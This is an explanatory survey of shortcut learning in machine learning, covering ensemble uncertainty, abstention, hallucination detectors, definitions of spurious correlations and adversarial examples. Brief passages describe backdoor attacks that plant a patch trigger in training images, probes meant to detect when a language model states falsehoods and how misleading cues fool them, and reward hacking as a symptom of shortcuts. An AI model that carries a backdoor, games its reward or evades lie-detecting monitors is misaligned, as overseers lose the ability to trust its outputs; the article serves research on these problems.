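Wimmer and colleagues tested ensembles on inputs where the shortcut was missing. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and trained ensembles of three small networks. In some versions, they coloured the training images red, green or blue according to class. In others, they added a single coloured pixel in the corner. The shortcut appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They then tested the networks on uncoloured zeros, which belonged to none of the classes.

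When 95% or 100% of the training images had the colour, the ensemble members were almost fully confident but chose different labels, so epistemic uncertainty was close to its maximum and aleatoric uncertainty was close to zero. Without a shortcut, the ensemble's uncertainty varied from one image of a zero to another and was a mixture of the two kinds. The coloured pixel had a weaker effect, which appeared only when the shortcut was strong. When every training image had the pixel, the members disagreed at first but agreed again as training went on. Wimmer and colleagues describe this as a sort of model collapse.

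The disagreement is easy to understand for networks that have learned little besides colour. When every training image was coloured, the ensemble correctly classified only 41% of uncoloured digits from the three familiar classes, compared with 97% for an ensemble trained without colour. Training did not constrain how such a network classifies uncoloured digits, so its answer may depend largely on its random initialization.

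However, the charts cover only the 20% of predictions with the least confidence, so typical disagreement was probably lower. Three networks that each picked one of the three labels at random, with full confidence, would all choose different labels 22% of the time (6 of 27 combinations). The charts are therefore about as consistent with arbitrary guessing as with a more systematic conflict. An ensemble of five networks showed a similar tendency with colour.

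### Why the two experiments don't conflict

In Ming and colleagues' experiment, a stronger shortcut made unfamiliar images harder to detect, but in this one it produced a clear warning. This is partly because the empty scenes contained the shortcut, while the zeros did not. Networks can all respond the same way to an empty scene such as a lake, even if they respond differently when the colour is missing.

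That cannot be the whole explanation, because detection also got worse for house numbers, which contain neither background. The experiments also measured different things, since Ming and colleagues scored one network at a time while Wimmer and colleagues compared three. The individual networks in the digit experiment were almost fully confident about the zeros in the charts, so any one network's confidence would have given little warning either.

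The digit result also differs from the pattern Abe and colleagues found, in which ensemble members disagreed little when each was confident. A missing shortcut may be one of the cases where an ensemble reveals something a single network cannot. A red zero would be a harder test, because all three networks would probably assign it to the class 1–3 and no longer disagree.

Both experiments are small, and neither measured both quantities on the same images. Wimmer and colleagues warn against treating high epistemic uncertainty as a sign of shortcut learning. Ensemble members can disagree because the data are ambiguous, or agree because they all learned the same shortcut.

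### Errors that every member shares

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete". A model's expected error comes from noise in the data, bias and variance. Variance is how much predictions differ between training runs or training sets, and bias is the error that remains when those predictions are averaged. Disagreement between ensemble members measures variance, so it misses any error that they all share.

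Their main example is a regression problem in which each network in an ensemble predicts a number and how much noise surrounds it. In one region, the true curve oscillates quickly and the data contain almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty was therefore high and the epistemic uncertainty low, although the error came from the models and not from noise.

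A short calculation shows how this happens. If the true value is f, the prediction is f̂ and the noise has variance σ², the average squared error is

E[(y − f̂)²] = σ² + (f − f̂)²

If the noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is too high by 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26. A network that estimates noise from its own errors will therefore estimate a variance 26 times the true one. If every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, their disagreement is zero.

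An imperfect shortcut can also make an ensemble's uncertainty misleading. Suppose every member relies on a feature that predicts which of two labels is correct 90% of the time, and every member gives the predicted label a probability of 90%. The ensemble has 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. This wrongly suggests that the pictures are ambiguous, when the core feature would determine the label.

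A shortcut that is right for every training example is harder to detect than the members' shared error in the regression example. The training data contradicted that error, which then appeared as noise. The shortcut produces no training errors that could reveal it, so both kinds of uncertainty can be zero. The paper's examples do not include shortcuts, but its argument applies directly to them.

Jiménez and colleagues also object that members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects random starting weights and the order of the examples, but not how the predictions would change with a different training set. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, agree that ensembles capture only this randomness in training, but found that it made up most of the epistemic uncertainty in their classification experiments. The dispute matters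 little for shortcuts, because a new training set from the same source would contain the same shortcut, and networks trained on different samples could still make the same error.

Members of an ensemble can also agree too much for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that process graphs, such as molecules or road networks. Independently trained members made such similar predictions that ensembling raised the likelihood of the right labels by less than 1% in classification, compared with roughly 20% in earlier work on images. The researchers link this similarity to how these networks smooth information across neighbouring points in the graph.

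Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, for instance with held-out data. Those data would expose a shortcut only if they included examples where the shortcut fails.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

Uncertainty estimates are often meant to determine when a system should hand a case to a person. In selective classification, the model answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but it can make them less accurate for groups of people or images for which the shortcut already works poorly.

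*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) used five datasets with known shortcuts to test models that abstain when their confidence is low. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell, because the models were wrong about that group more often when they were more confident. On Waterbirds, CivilComments and a set of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose at some confidence thresholds and fell at others. On MNLI, when the model answered only half the items, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, but accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

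In the X-ray task, the shortcut was a chest tube or other support device, and the classifier did worst on patients who had fluid around the lung but no such device. A system that refers only uncertain cases to a doctor could miss these patients, who may be untreated, if it misclassifies them with high confidence.

To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues give each answer a signed confidence, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. They prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including bell curves, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. The table shows an example with two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1.5 for most examples and −0.25 for the worst group. The model abstains when its confidence is below 1, which corresponds to a probability of 88%.

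| Group | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy with abstaining | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most examples | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| Worst group | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The model abstains more often on the worst group, as it should. But it discards a larger share of the group's right answers (74%) than of its wrong ones (62%), because the wrong answers tend to have higher confidence scores. Temperature scaling cannot correct this when there are two labels, because it changes the scores but not their order. Jones and colleagues found similar problems when they estimated confidence with dropout.

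Reducing the shortcut's influence before letting the model abstain was the remedy that worked. For networks trained with group DRO, which requires labels for the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose consistently as the networks abstained more. It rose about as fast as it would have if they had abstained equally across groups, though slightly slower on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

### Ensembles trained to disagree

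If the networks in an ensemble all learn the same shortcut despite their different random starts, developers can deliberately train them to differ. Wimmer and colleagues cite two ways of doing this. Teney and colleagues (2022) added a penalty during training, while Pagliardini and colleagues (2023) and Scimeca and colleagues (2024) exposed the networks to out-of-distribution data.

The stars and moons example shows why this could help. Location and outline both fit all the training images, so every network in an ordinary fully connected ensemble may use location. Suppose the developer adds unlabelled images with the shapes in new places, and trains two networks to fit the training set while giving different answers on the new images. One network can still use location, but the training pushes the other towards a different rule. If it learns the outline, the two will disagree about a star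 in a moon's usual place, and the ensemble will have 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty instead of none.

Rewarding disagreement does not favour the core feature, however. The other network might count white pixels, which also separates the stars from the moons, so someone still has to examine the rules the networks have learned and decide which one to use. The method also needs images on which the rules give different answers, because networks that fit the training labels cannot disagree on the training images. And since the networks are trained to disagree, high epistemic uncertainty may reflect the training method more than real doubt about the image.

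## Do shortcuts mislead uncertainty estimates for language models?

Shortcuts mislead uncertainty estimates for language models. If a correlation in the training data points strongly to a wrong answer, a model can give that answer with high confidence and repeat it on every attempt. Methods for detecting false answers can also rely on shortcuts, such as answer length, and this has inflated some of their published scores.

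### Confidence, agreement and probes

Researchers call a fluent but false or unsupported answer a hallucination. One family of detection methods uses the model's own confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which tends to fall as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, a two-token answer has a probability of 81% and a ten-token answer 35%. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the L tokens:

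perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

It is 1.11 for both answers. Other confidence methods ask the model to rate its answer, for instance from 1 to 5.

Agreement methods sample several answers from the model to the same question. Semantic entropy groups these answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that reads the model's internal activations. Researchers train it on answers already marked right or wrong.

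The usual score for all three families is again the AUC, which here measures how often a method gives a wrong answer higher uncertainty than a right one (0.5 is chance).

### A shortcut of known strength

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on a shortcut whose strength they controlled. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes, such as birth city and employer. With probability ρ, they gave a person the attribute value assigned to that person's surname. Otherwise, they drew the value at random from all possible values. With ρ at 0.9 and 100 possible cities, guessing a person's birth city from their surname would be right 90.1% of the time.

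They trained models similar to GPT-2 on 50 descriptions of each of 10,000 people, then on questions and answers covering half of those people. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of copies of these people with a changed middle name. The copies were not in the training data, so any birthplace a model gave for them counted as a hallucination.

The detectors were perplexity, two measures of entropy over the next token, a score based on attention patterns, and linear probes. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most were of little use. The models also tended to give unfamiliar people the birthplace assigned to their surname, which is direct evidence that they used the shortcut. Detection declined in the same way for SmolLM2-1.7B, which had been trained on ordinary text before it was trained on the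 invented people.

A shortcut in the wording had a similar effect. When the researchers tied questions about a person's profession to one phrasing, the AUC of perplexity started near 1.0 and fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

Wang and colleagues also tried refusal training, which teaches a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, the trained models refused fewer of these questions and correctly answered fewer questions about people they had learned about. Larger models did no better, although the comparison covered only models with about 100 million to one billion parameters.

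The definition of a hallucination in this experiment is strict. At a ρ of 0.9, guessing from the surname would be right for about 90% of new people generated in the same way, so a model 90% confident in such a guess would be well calibrated. The experiment therefore shows that confidence does not distinguish a remembered fact from a good guess, but not that the confidence is unjustified.

The same applies to the paper's theorem about kernel regression. It shows that models that fit every training example and still generalise will be confident about new inputs wherever a correlation predicts the label 99% of the time. That confidence would be justified for 99% of those inputs. A model that only memorised its training data would make new inputs easy to detect, but it would learn no general patterns.

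### The same wrong answer ten times

Shortcuts do harm in cases that don't fit the usual pattern. Suppose 90% of the people in a model's training data whose surnames end in "-kov" were born in Russia. If someone asks where an unfamiliar person with such a surname was born, the model gives "Russia" a probability of 90% and "Canada" 10%, even if the person was born in Canada.

Agreement methods often sample at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. "Russia" then has a probability of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%, and ten sampled answers will all be "Russia" 88% of the time. The table compares this case with two others.

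| Person | Ten answers | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data, born in Russia | "Russia" ten times | 0 bits | Right |
| Unfamiliar "-kov" surname, born in Canada | "Russia" ten times | 0 bits | Wrong |
| Unfamiliar surname that gives no clue | Four countries, named 3, 3, 2 and 2 times | 1.97 bits | Mostly wrong |

Disagreement among a model's sampled answers about a person's birthplace reveals guessing only when the surname offers no clue. If someone born in Canada has a surname that suggests another country, the model can guess that country consistently, and its answers will agree just as they would if it knew the birthplace. A probe could help only if remembering and guessing differ detectably in the model's activations.

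### Repeated errors in larger models

Nobody outside the companies can set ρ for a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of the association from Wikipedia. They took the people, places and other entities named in a question and in the model's answer, and divided the number of articles mentioning both by the number mentioning either. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Where the association was stronger, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more often across ten attempts. On the two smaller open models, most detectors did barely better than guessing in the group with the strongest association, out of five.

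In one example, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.0785 for the wrong society and 0.0099 for the right one.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the experiment with invented people because the researchers did not vary the association. Questions with strongly associated answers may also differ in topic or difficulty.

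In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors, whatever their cause. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's standard answer. The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
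| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe combined with a probe on another model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The drop for semantic entropy follows from the definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the answers agree. The drops for the other methods are more informative. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between answers, but about the same number of repeated errors, or slightly more.

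Adding another model helped because models seldom repeat each other's errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept giving a wrong answer. The overlap would probably be higher if associations found throughout web text caused most of these errors, but it may be low just because Llama, the larger model, knew more of the answers. Tan and colleagues did not investigate the causes.

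### When the scoring rule rewards length

To score a detector, researchers first have to decide which answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so the score is

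2 × (1 × 1/6) / (1 + 1/6) = 0.29

Under a common cut-off of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. A method that assigns high uncertainty to long answers is then scored as correct for flagging it.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares this rule with grading by a language model, which agreed much better with human judgements. For Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches, switching to the language model grader lowered the AUC of perplexity from 0.852 to 0.584 and that of semantic entropy from 0.836 to 0.729. But for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the switch raised the AUC of perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. In another experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised a detector's AUC from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition didn't change the facts in the answers.

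Marking errors do not always favour one method over another. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) work out what happens when the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Their result simplifies to

measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) · (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of answers marked right that are right, and b is the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. If both are 90%, methods with true AUCs of 0.8 and 0.7 will score 0.74 and 0.66. The scores shrink, but the better method stays ahead. If the marking errors and the uncertainty score both depend on length, the worse method can come out ahead.

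Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven rules for marking answers, and found that the methods' ranking depended on the rule. Using the number of tokens or characters in an answer as the uncertainty estimate was competitive under rules based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model marked the answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* found length more useful than the other paper did. Even when a language model marked the answers, the average length of several Mistral answers had an AUC of 0.713, compared with 0.635 for perplexity and 0.732 for semantic entropy. The two papers used different prompts, which may explain the disagreement. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, length helps detect errors, but it is still a shortcut that fails on short wrong answers and long correct ones.

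### When the task gives the answer away

RAGTruth, a widely used benchmark, combines question answering, summarising, and writing text from structured data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that 86% of Llama 2 7B's answers on the structured-data task contained hallucinations, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A rule that flagged every answer on the structured-data task and no others had an AUC of 0.71. ReDeEP, the leading detector based on a model's internal workings, scored 0.73 to 0.75.

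When the tasks were scored separately, one version of ReDeEP got 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data. Pooling the tasks had inflated its score, just as pooling X-rays from two hospital systems inflated the pneumonia detector's score.

At least one detector depends less on the task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.894 on RAGTruth for a probe on a separate model that reads the finished answer. Scoring each task separately and averaging the results lowered this only to 0.859.

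Other benchmarks reveal the answer in their text. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six benchmarks, four of which put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the answers' wording reached an AUC of 0.98. That comparison uses the reference answer, which a detector in normal use would not have, so the result does not prove that every detector exploited the wording. On HaluBench, where models answer freely, two probes trained on labelled answers reached an AUC of about 0.91, while methods that need no labels performed close to chance.

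On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, far below the figure in *Grounding Probes*. The small sample may explain part of this gap, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth answers and trained on 400 of them.

### Probes that follow something other than truth

A probe can also learn cues specific to its training data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe that scored 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole, but only 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

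Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets. Probes transferred fairly well between sets of general factual questions, but poorly from these to biology or mathematics. Training a probe on six datasets did not make it reliable on the seventh. With the usual threshold, such probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average. Setting the threshold more cautiously reduced this to 9%, but also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

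The word "orthogonal" in the title is somewhat strong. The probes' learned directions mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5, but two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Poor transfer also doesn't prove that a probe uses a shortcut, since a model may represent errors in arithmetic and errors in biology differently.

A more direct test makes a cue conflict with the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to probes meant to detect statements that contradict what a model would normally say. In one case, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer is written as "(13)", which breaks the formatting instruction, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it.

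On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had AUCs between 0.03 and 0.39 on this test. They usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful, so they tracked obedience to the instruction more than truth. The exception scored 0.96 here but 0 on a test where the truth conflicted with the beliefs of a character the model was playing.

The researchers then trained a new probe with added examples in which the prompt demands a false answer. It scored 1.0 on this test, as expected, since the added examples were designed to break the link. It also scored 0.976 at separating true from false statements when the model was playing characters such as a flat-earther, a task it had not been trained on. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other misleading cues remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests of specific cues but only 0.171 with these characters.

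### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of an uncertainty estimate would compare right and wrong answers of similar length from the same task, graded by a method that people have checked. It would also report how well length, task and wording predict errors on their own. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend training or tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. This advice also applies to methods that need no labels but have adjustable settings.

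A test of whether a detector relies on a shortcut also has to hold the shortcut fixed. Wang and colleagues do this well by changing a person's middle name, so that the questions about the familiar and unfamiliar person differ by a single word and share a surname. A detector that reacts only to the surname will treat both questions alike.

For existing models, researchers could match right and wrong answers by how strongly they are associated with the question in Wikipedia. They could then report results separately for questions where the most strongly associated answer is wrong, similar to measuring worst-group accuracy for classifiers.

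## Who decides what counts as a shortcut?

People decide what counts as a shortcut when they choose what a model is for and where it should work. The training data don't determine which rule is the shortcut, because several rules usually fit them equally well, as location and outline did for the stars and moons. Geirhos and colleagues left the choice between such rules to the observer. Researchers have since offered more precise definitions, but each still depends on someone's judgement about which tasks, conditions or harms matter.

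*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with landbirds and waterbirds. The same photographs could be used to classify a bird by its body or by its habitat. The background is a shortcut in the first task but the relevant feature in the second, where the bird's body is the shortcut.

Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle raises the same difficulty, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) applies it to neural networks. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald found so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because the word is entrenched in their habits. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice properties that were useful to track. A neural network has no such history, so it may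 learn to use properties that people would never consider.

### Five definitions and one cow

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers to see what machine learning researchers mean by the term. Only 12 used a causal definition. The others mostly relied on four working meanings, and many papers used more than one. The table applies all five meanings to grass as evidence for a cow.

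| A correlation is spurious if ... | Papers | Is grass a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| it fails on new data | 126 (44%) | Yes, if the model will meet cows elsewhere |
| it is irrelevant to the task | 104 (36%) | Yes, if the task is to name the animal |
| using it does harm | 80 (28%) | Yes, if someone suffers from the mistakes |
| a person would not use it | 53 (18%) | Partly, because people use scenery too |
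| it is not causal | 12 (4%) | Yes, but the reason depends on what the label records |

Bell and Wang settled on these categories through reading and discussion, so other readers might sort some papers differently. Such differences are unlikely to change the finding that causal definitions are rare.

The most common definition, failure on new data, is incomplete unless it specifies the new data. Grass helps a model identify cows in photographs from one dairy farm but not in photographs from a beach. Every correlation fails under some conceivable change, so all correlations would be spurious without a limit on which changes count. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely set such a limit.

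*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines a feature as stable if the probability of the label given the feature is the same in every environment, and unstable if it differs. Someone still has to list the environments, and the definition can be too strict. Suppose a cow-shaped outline appears in 90% of photographs with cows and 10% of those without. In an environment where half of all photographs show cows, 90% of the photographs with the outline contain a cow. In an environment where only a tenth show cows, the figure is 50%. The outline is therefore unstable under this definition, even though cows look the same in both environments.

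The causal definition's answer depends on which way the causation runs, although it seems firmer because replacing the grass with sand leaves the animal a cow. Eisenstein (2022) notes in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the direction is often unclear for labelled text. It is often unclear for photographs too. If the label records which animal stood in the field, the cow caused the outline in the picture, so the outline is no more a cause of the label than the grass is. But the outline did help cause the label if somebody wrote it after looking at the picture.

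A correlation without a causal link can also be useful. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase affects both the tide and the brightness of the night, so the brightness helps predict the tide, although shining a lamp on the sea would not change the tide. One reason to distrust non-causal features, though, is Eisenstein's point that how often things occur together tends to change from place to place, while basic facts about them are more stable. For example, cows' surroundings vary more between regions than their anatomy does.

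Human practice is an uncertain standard as well. People recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, according to research that Geirhos and colleagues cite, but they are affected much less than networks when those surroundings are missing. People use background cues such as grass too, so the objection is that networks depend on them too much. Perception also differs between societies, and a medical system that outperforms doctors may have to use signs that doctors overlook.

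*Navigating Shortcuts* adopts relevance as its standard. This works well for the cow example, but what counts as relevant depends entirely on the task, and labels often describe the task poorly. One ImageNet photograph labelled "tench" shows a person holding up a fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the list of labels includes the fish but has no entry for an angler.

The definitions can also conflict. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so a comment that mentions one is more likely to be abusive. This correlation is real and stable. A moderation system that uses it may do well on new data and still remove harmless comments by or about those groups. The chest-tube shortcut could likewise work at every hospital and still harm untreated patients.

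### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and that adversarial changes alter these patterns. Many researchers had regarded the resulting errors as flaws in the networks.

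In one experiment, researchers changed CIFAR-10 photographs imperceptibly until a standard network gave each one a chosen label, then relabeled the photographs to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs. When the labels were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

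Visible information could have contributed slightly to that result, so a second version of the experiment is more convincing. In this version, each class had its own fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. A network that learned from the visible dogs would then classify ordinary dogs as cats. Accuracy was still 43.7%, which was only possible if the network used the faint patterns.

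These patterns predict labels on new photographs, so an ordinary test gives no reason to call them spurious. People object to them because they think a change they can't see should not alter the answer. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a "human phenomenon".

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, replied that a real feature should be useful for more than one kind of training. They made one set of images containing only the fragile patterns and another containing only patterns that survive small changes. They trained networks on each set by ordinary classification and by three methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden patches. They fitted a simple classifier to each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was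 0.791 for the sturdier patterns and 0.307 for the fragile ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts specific to one training method. This narrows the earlier claim but doesn't refute it, because a pattern can predict the label on new photographs even if a network trained to fill in patches never learns it.

Buckner suggests a third category, artifacts, between real features and noise. A lens flare shows where the light came from, but the camera produces it and it isn't part of the scene. Whether it is a nuisance depends on the purpose, since film directors sometimes add flares deliberately. Buckner proposes checking whether different methods find the same pattern, much as Li and colleagues did, and whether changing the pattern changes the thing under study. He warns against dismissing a pattern just because people can't perceive it. Some birds' plumage, for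 example, looks dull to people but vivid to other birds, which see more colours.

### Putting an unstable cue to use

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* argues that the usual advice, to avoid features whose link to the label changes, discards useful information. In one experiment, a stable feature matched the label 75% of the time in every environment. An unstable feature matched it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training relied on the unstable feature and scored 9.9% on the test, while invariant risk minimisation used the stable one and scored 74.9%.

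But a cue that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, as long as the classifier reverses it. The paper's method did so without any labels from the test environment, and scored 89.2%. It first uses the stable feature to give the new examples rough labels. If the two features are independent of each other within each class, the errors in the rough labels are unrelated to the unstable feature, and a formula can correct for them:

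P(y = 1 | u) = (P(ŷ = 1 | u) + a₀ − 1) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1)

Here u is the value of the unstable feature, y is the true label, ŷ is the rough label, and a₀ and a₁ are the shares of classes 0 and 1 whose rough labels are correct. Suppose both shares are 75%, and 30% of the examples with a certain value of u have the rough label 1. The proportion of those examples whose true label is 1 is then (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1), or 10%, so that value of u is strong evidence for label 0.

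A cow detector could adapt in the same way to a region where farmers keep cows in barns. Clear outlines would provide the rough labels, from which the detector could learn that grass is now evidence against a cow. On this view, grass is a harmful cue only when a model keeps using it the old way after its correlation with cows has changed.

The method needs a reliable stable feature, well-calibrated predictions from it, and plenty of unlabelled examples from the new place, so it cannot help with a single photograph of a cow on a beach. Its benefits were also smaller on real data. After training on other kinds of picture, it scored 71.8% on sketches, compared with 65.4% for ordinary training. On the tumour slides of Camelyon17, all the methods did about equally well once properly tuned.

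### When every word is suspect

In the broadest definition, from *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that when the goal is to understand language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" usually signals praise in a film review, but a competent reader also notices negation and sarcasm. In a dataset that tests understanding, each word should therefore occur equally often with every label. They concede that "amazing" is a useful cue for anyone who only wants to sort reviews accurately.

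Such balance is hard to achieve when people write the examples. Suppose that writers reject a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and try again. The share of examples with that word that are positive is then

p = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.2, p is 55.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more examples from the same writers doesn't reduce this imbalance but makes it easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of such imbalances in SNLI, and models had learned them. A word with a strong statistical link to a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 points on average, compared with words with weak links. The researchers gave the model single words, so the effect may be smaller in a full sentence.

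Eisenstein objects that this definition treats very different words alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only the link with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense. A word can also matter without correlating with the label. If negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, "not" alone doesn't help predict the label, but adding it to a sentence can still reverse the meaning.

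*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that a model needs but can't rely on alone. Negation belongs to the second group. A model that ignored "not" would avoid the shortcut BERT took on arguments, but it would also misread many of them.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, ask what would happen if developers tried to balance everything. In their example, a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. The words are balanced because each appears once with each label. But a model can memorise that "very good" is positive and then misclassify "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would require adding each one with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. Balancing every combination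 of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the labels.

Schwartz and Stanovsky add that fully balancing a dataset would be undesirable even if some information survived. People assume that someone who receives a gift is happy, unless they hear otherwise. This assumption is sometimes wrong, but language is hard to follow without such defaults. They would rather have models recognise when the context is insufficient, and then abstain or ask.

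The two sides disagree less when training data and test data are considered separately. A test set can balance "amazing" across positive and negative examples to check whether a model uses the rest of the sentence, while the training data keep the ordinary link between the word and positive sentiment. Schwartz and Stanovsky also accept that balancing removes some shortcuts, which is consistent with the gains from balancing backgrounds in Waterbirds. Their argument is a reason not to try to remove every correlation, and therefore not to define every correlation as a fault.

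### One problem or several?

Geirhos and colleagues counted adversarial examples, unfair decisions and reward hacking among the symptoms of shortcut learning. They qualified the first two claims, writing that shortcuts explain adversarial examples "at least partly" and that only some unfair decisions are linked to them. In all three cases, a system does well on the measure its designers chose but not in the way they wanted, though the causes and remedies differ.

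Adversarial examples overlap with shortcuts when they exploit patterns like those Ilyas and colleagues found. Networks trained to resist tiny changes also rely more on shape than most others do, which suggests some connection with the better-known shortcuts. But Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use predictive patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. These are not shortcuts under any of the five definitions, because the network isn't relying on a correlation in the data.

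Backdoor attacks fit the description better. An attacker adds a small coloured patch to some training images and gives them all the same label, so that the trained network assigns that label whenever the patch appears. *Navigating Shortcuts* points out that the link between patch and label is a spurious correlation planted by the attacker.

Unfair decisions can come from shortcuts, biased labels, or both. Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned from past decisions and favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from details such as the name of a women's college. If the aim was to find good employees, gender was a shortcut feature. But if the past decisions were biased, the labels were wrong too, and a tool that repeated the bias would score well on a test made of similar decisions. Correcting that requires better labels or a different target,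 and balancing the groups may not be enough.

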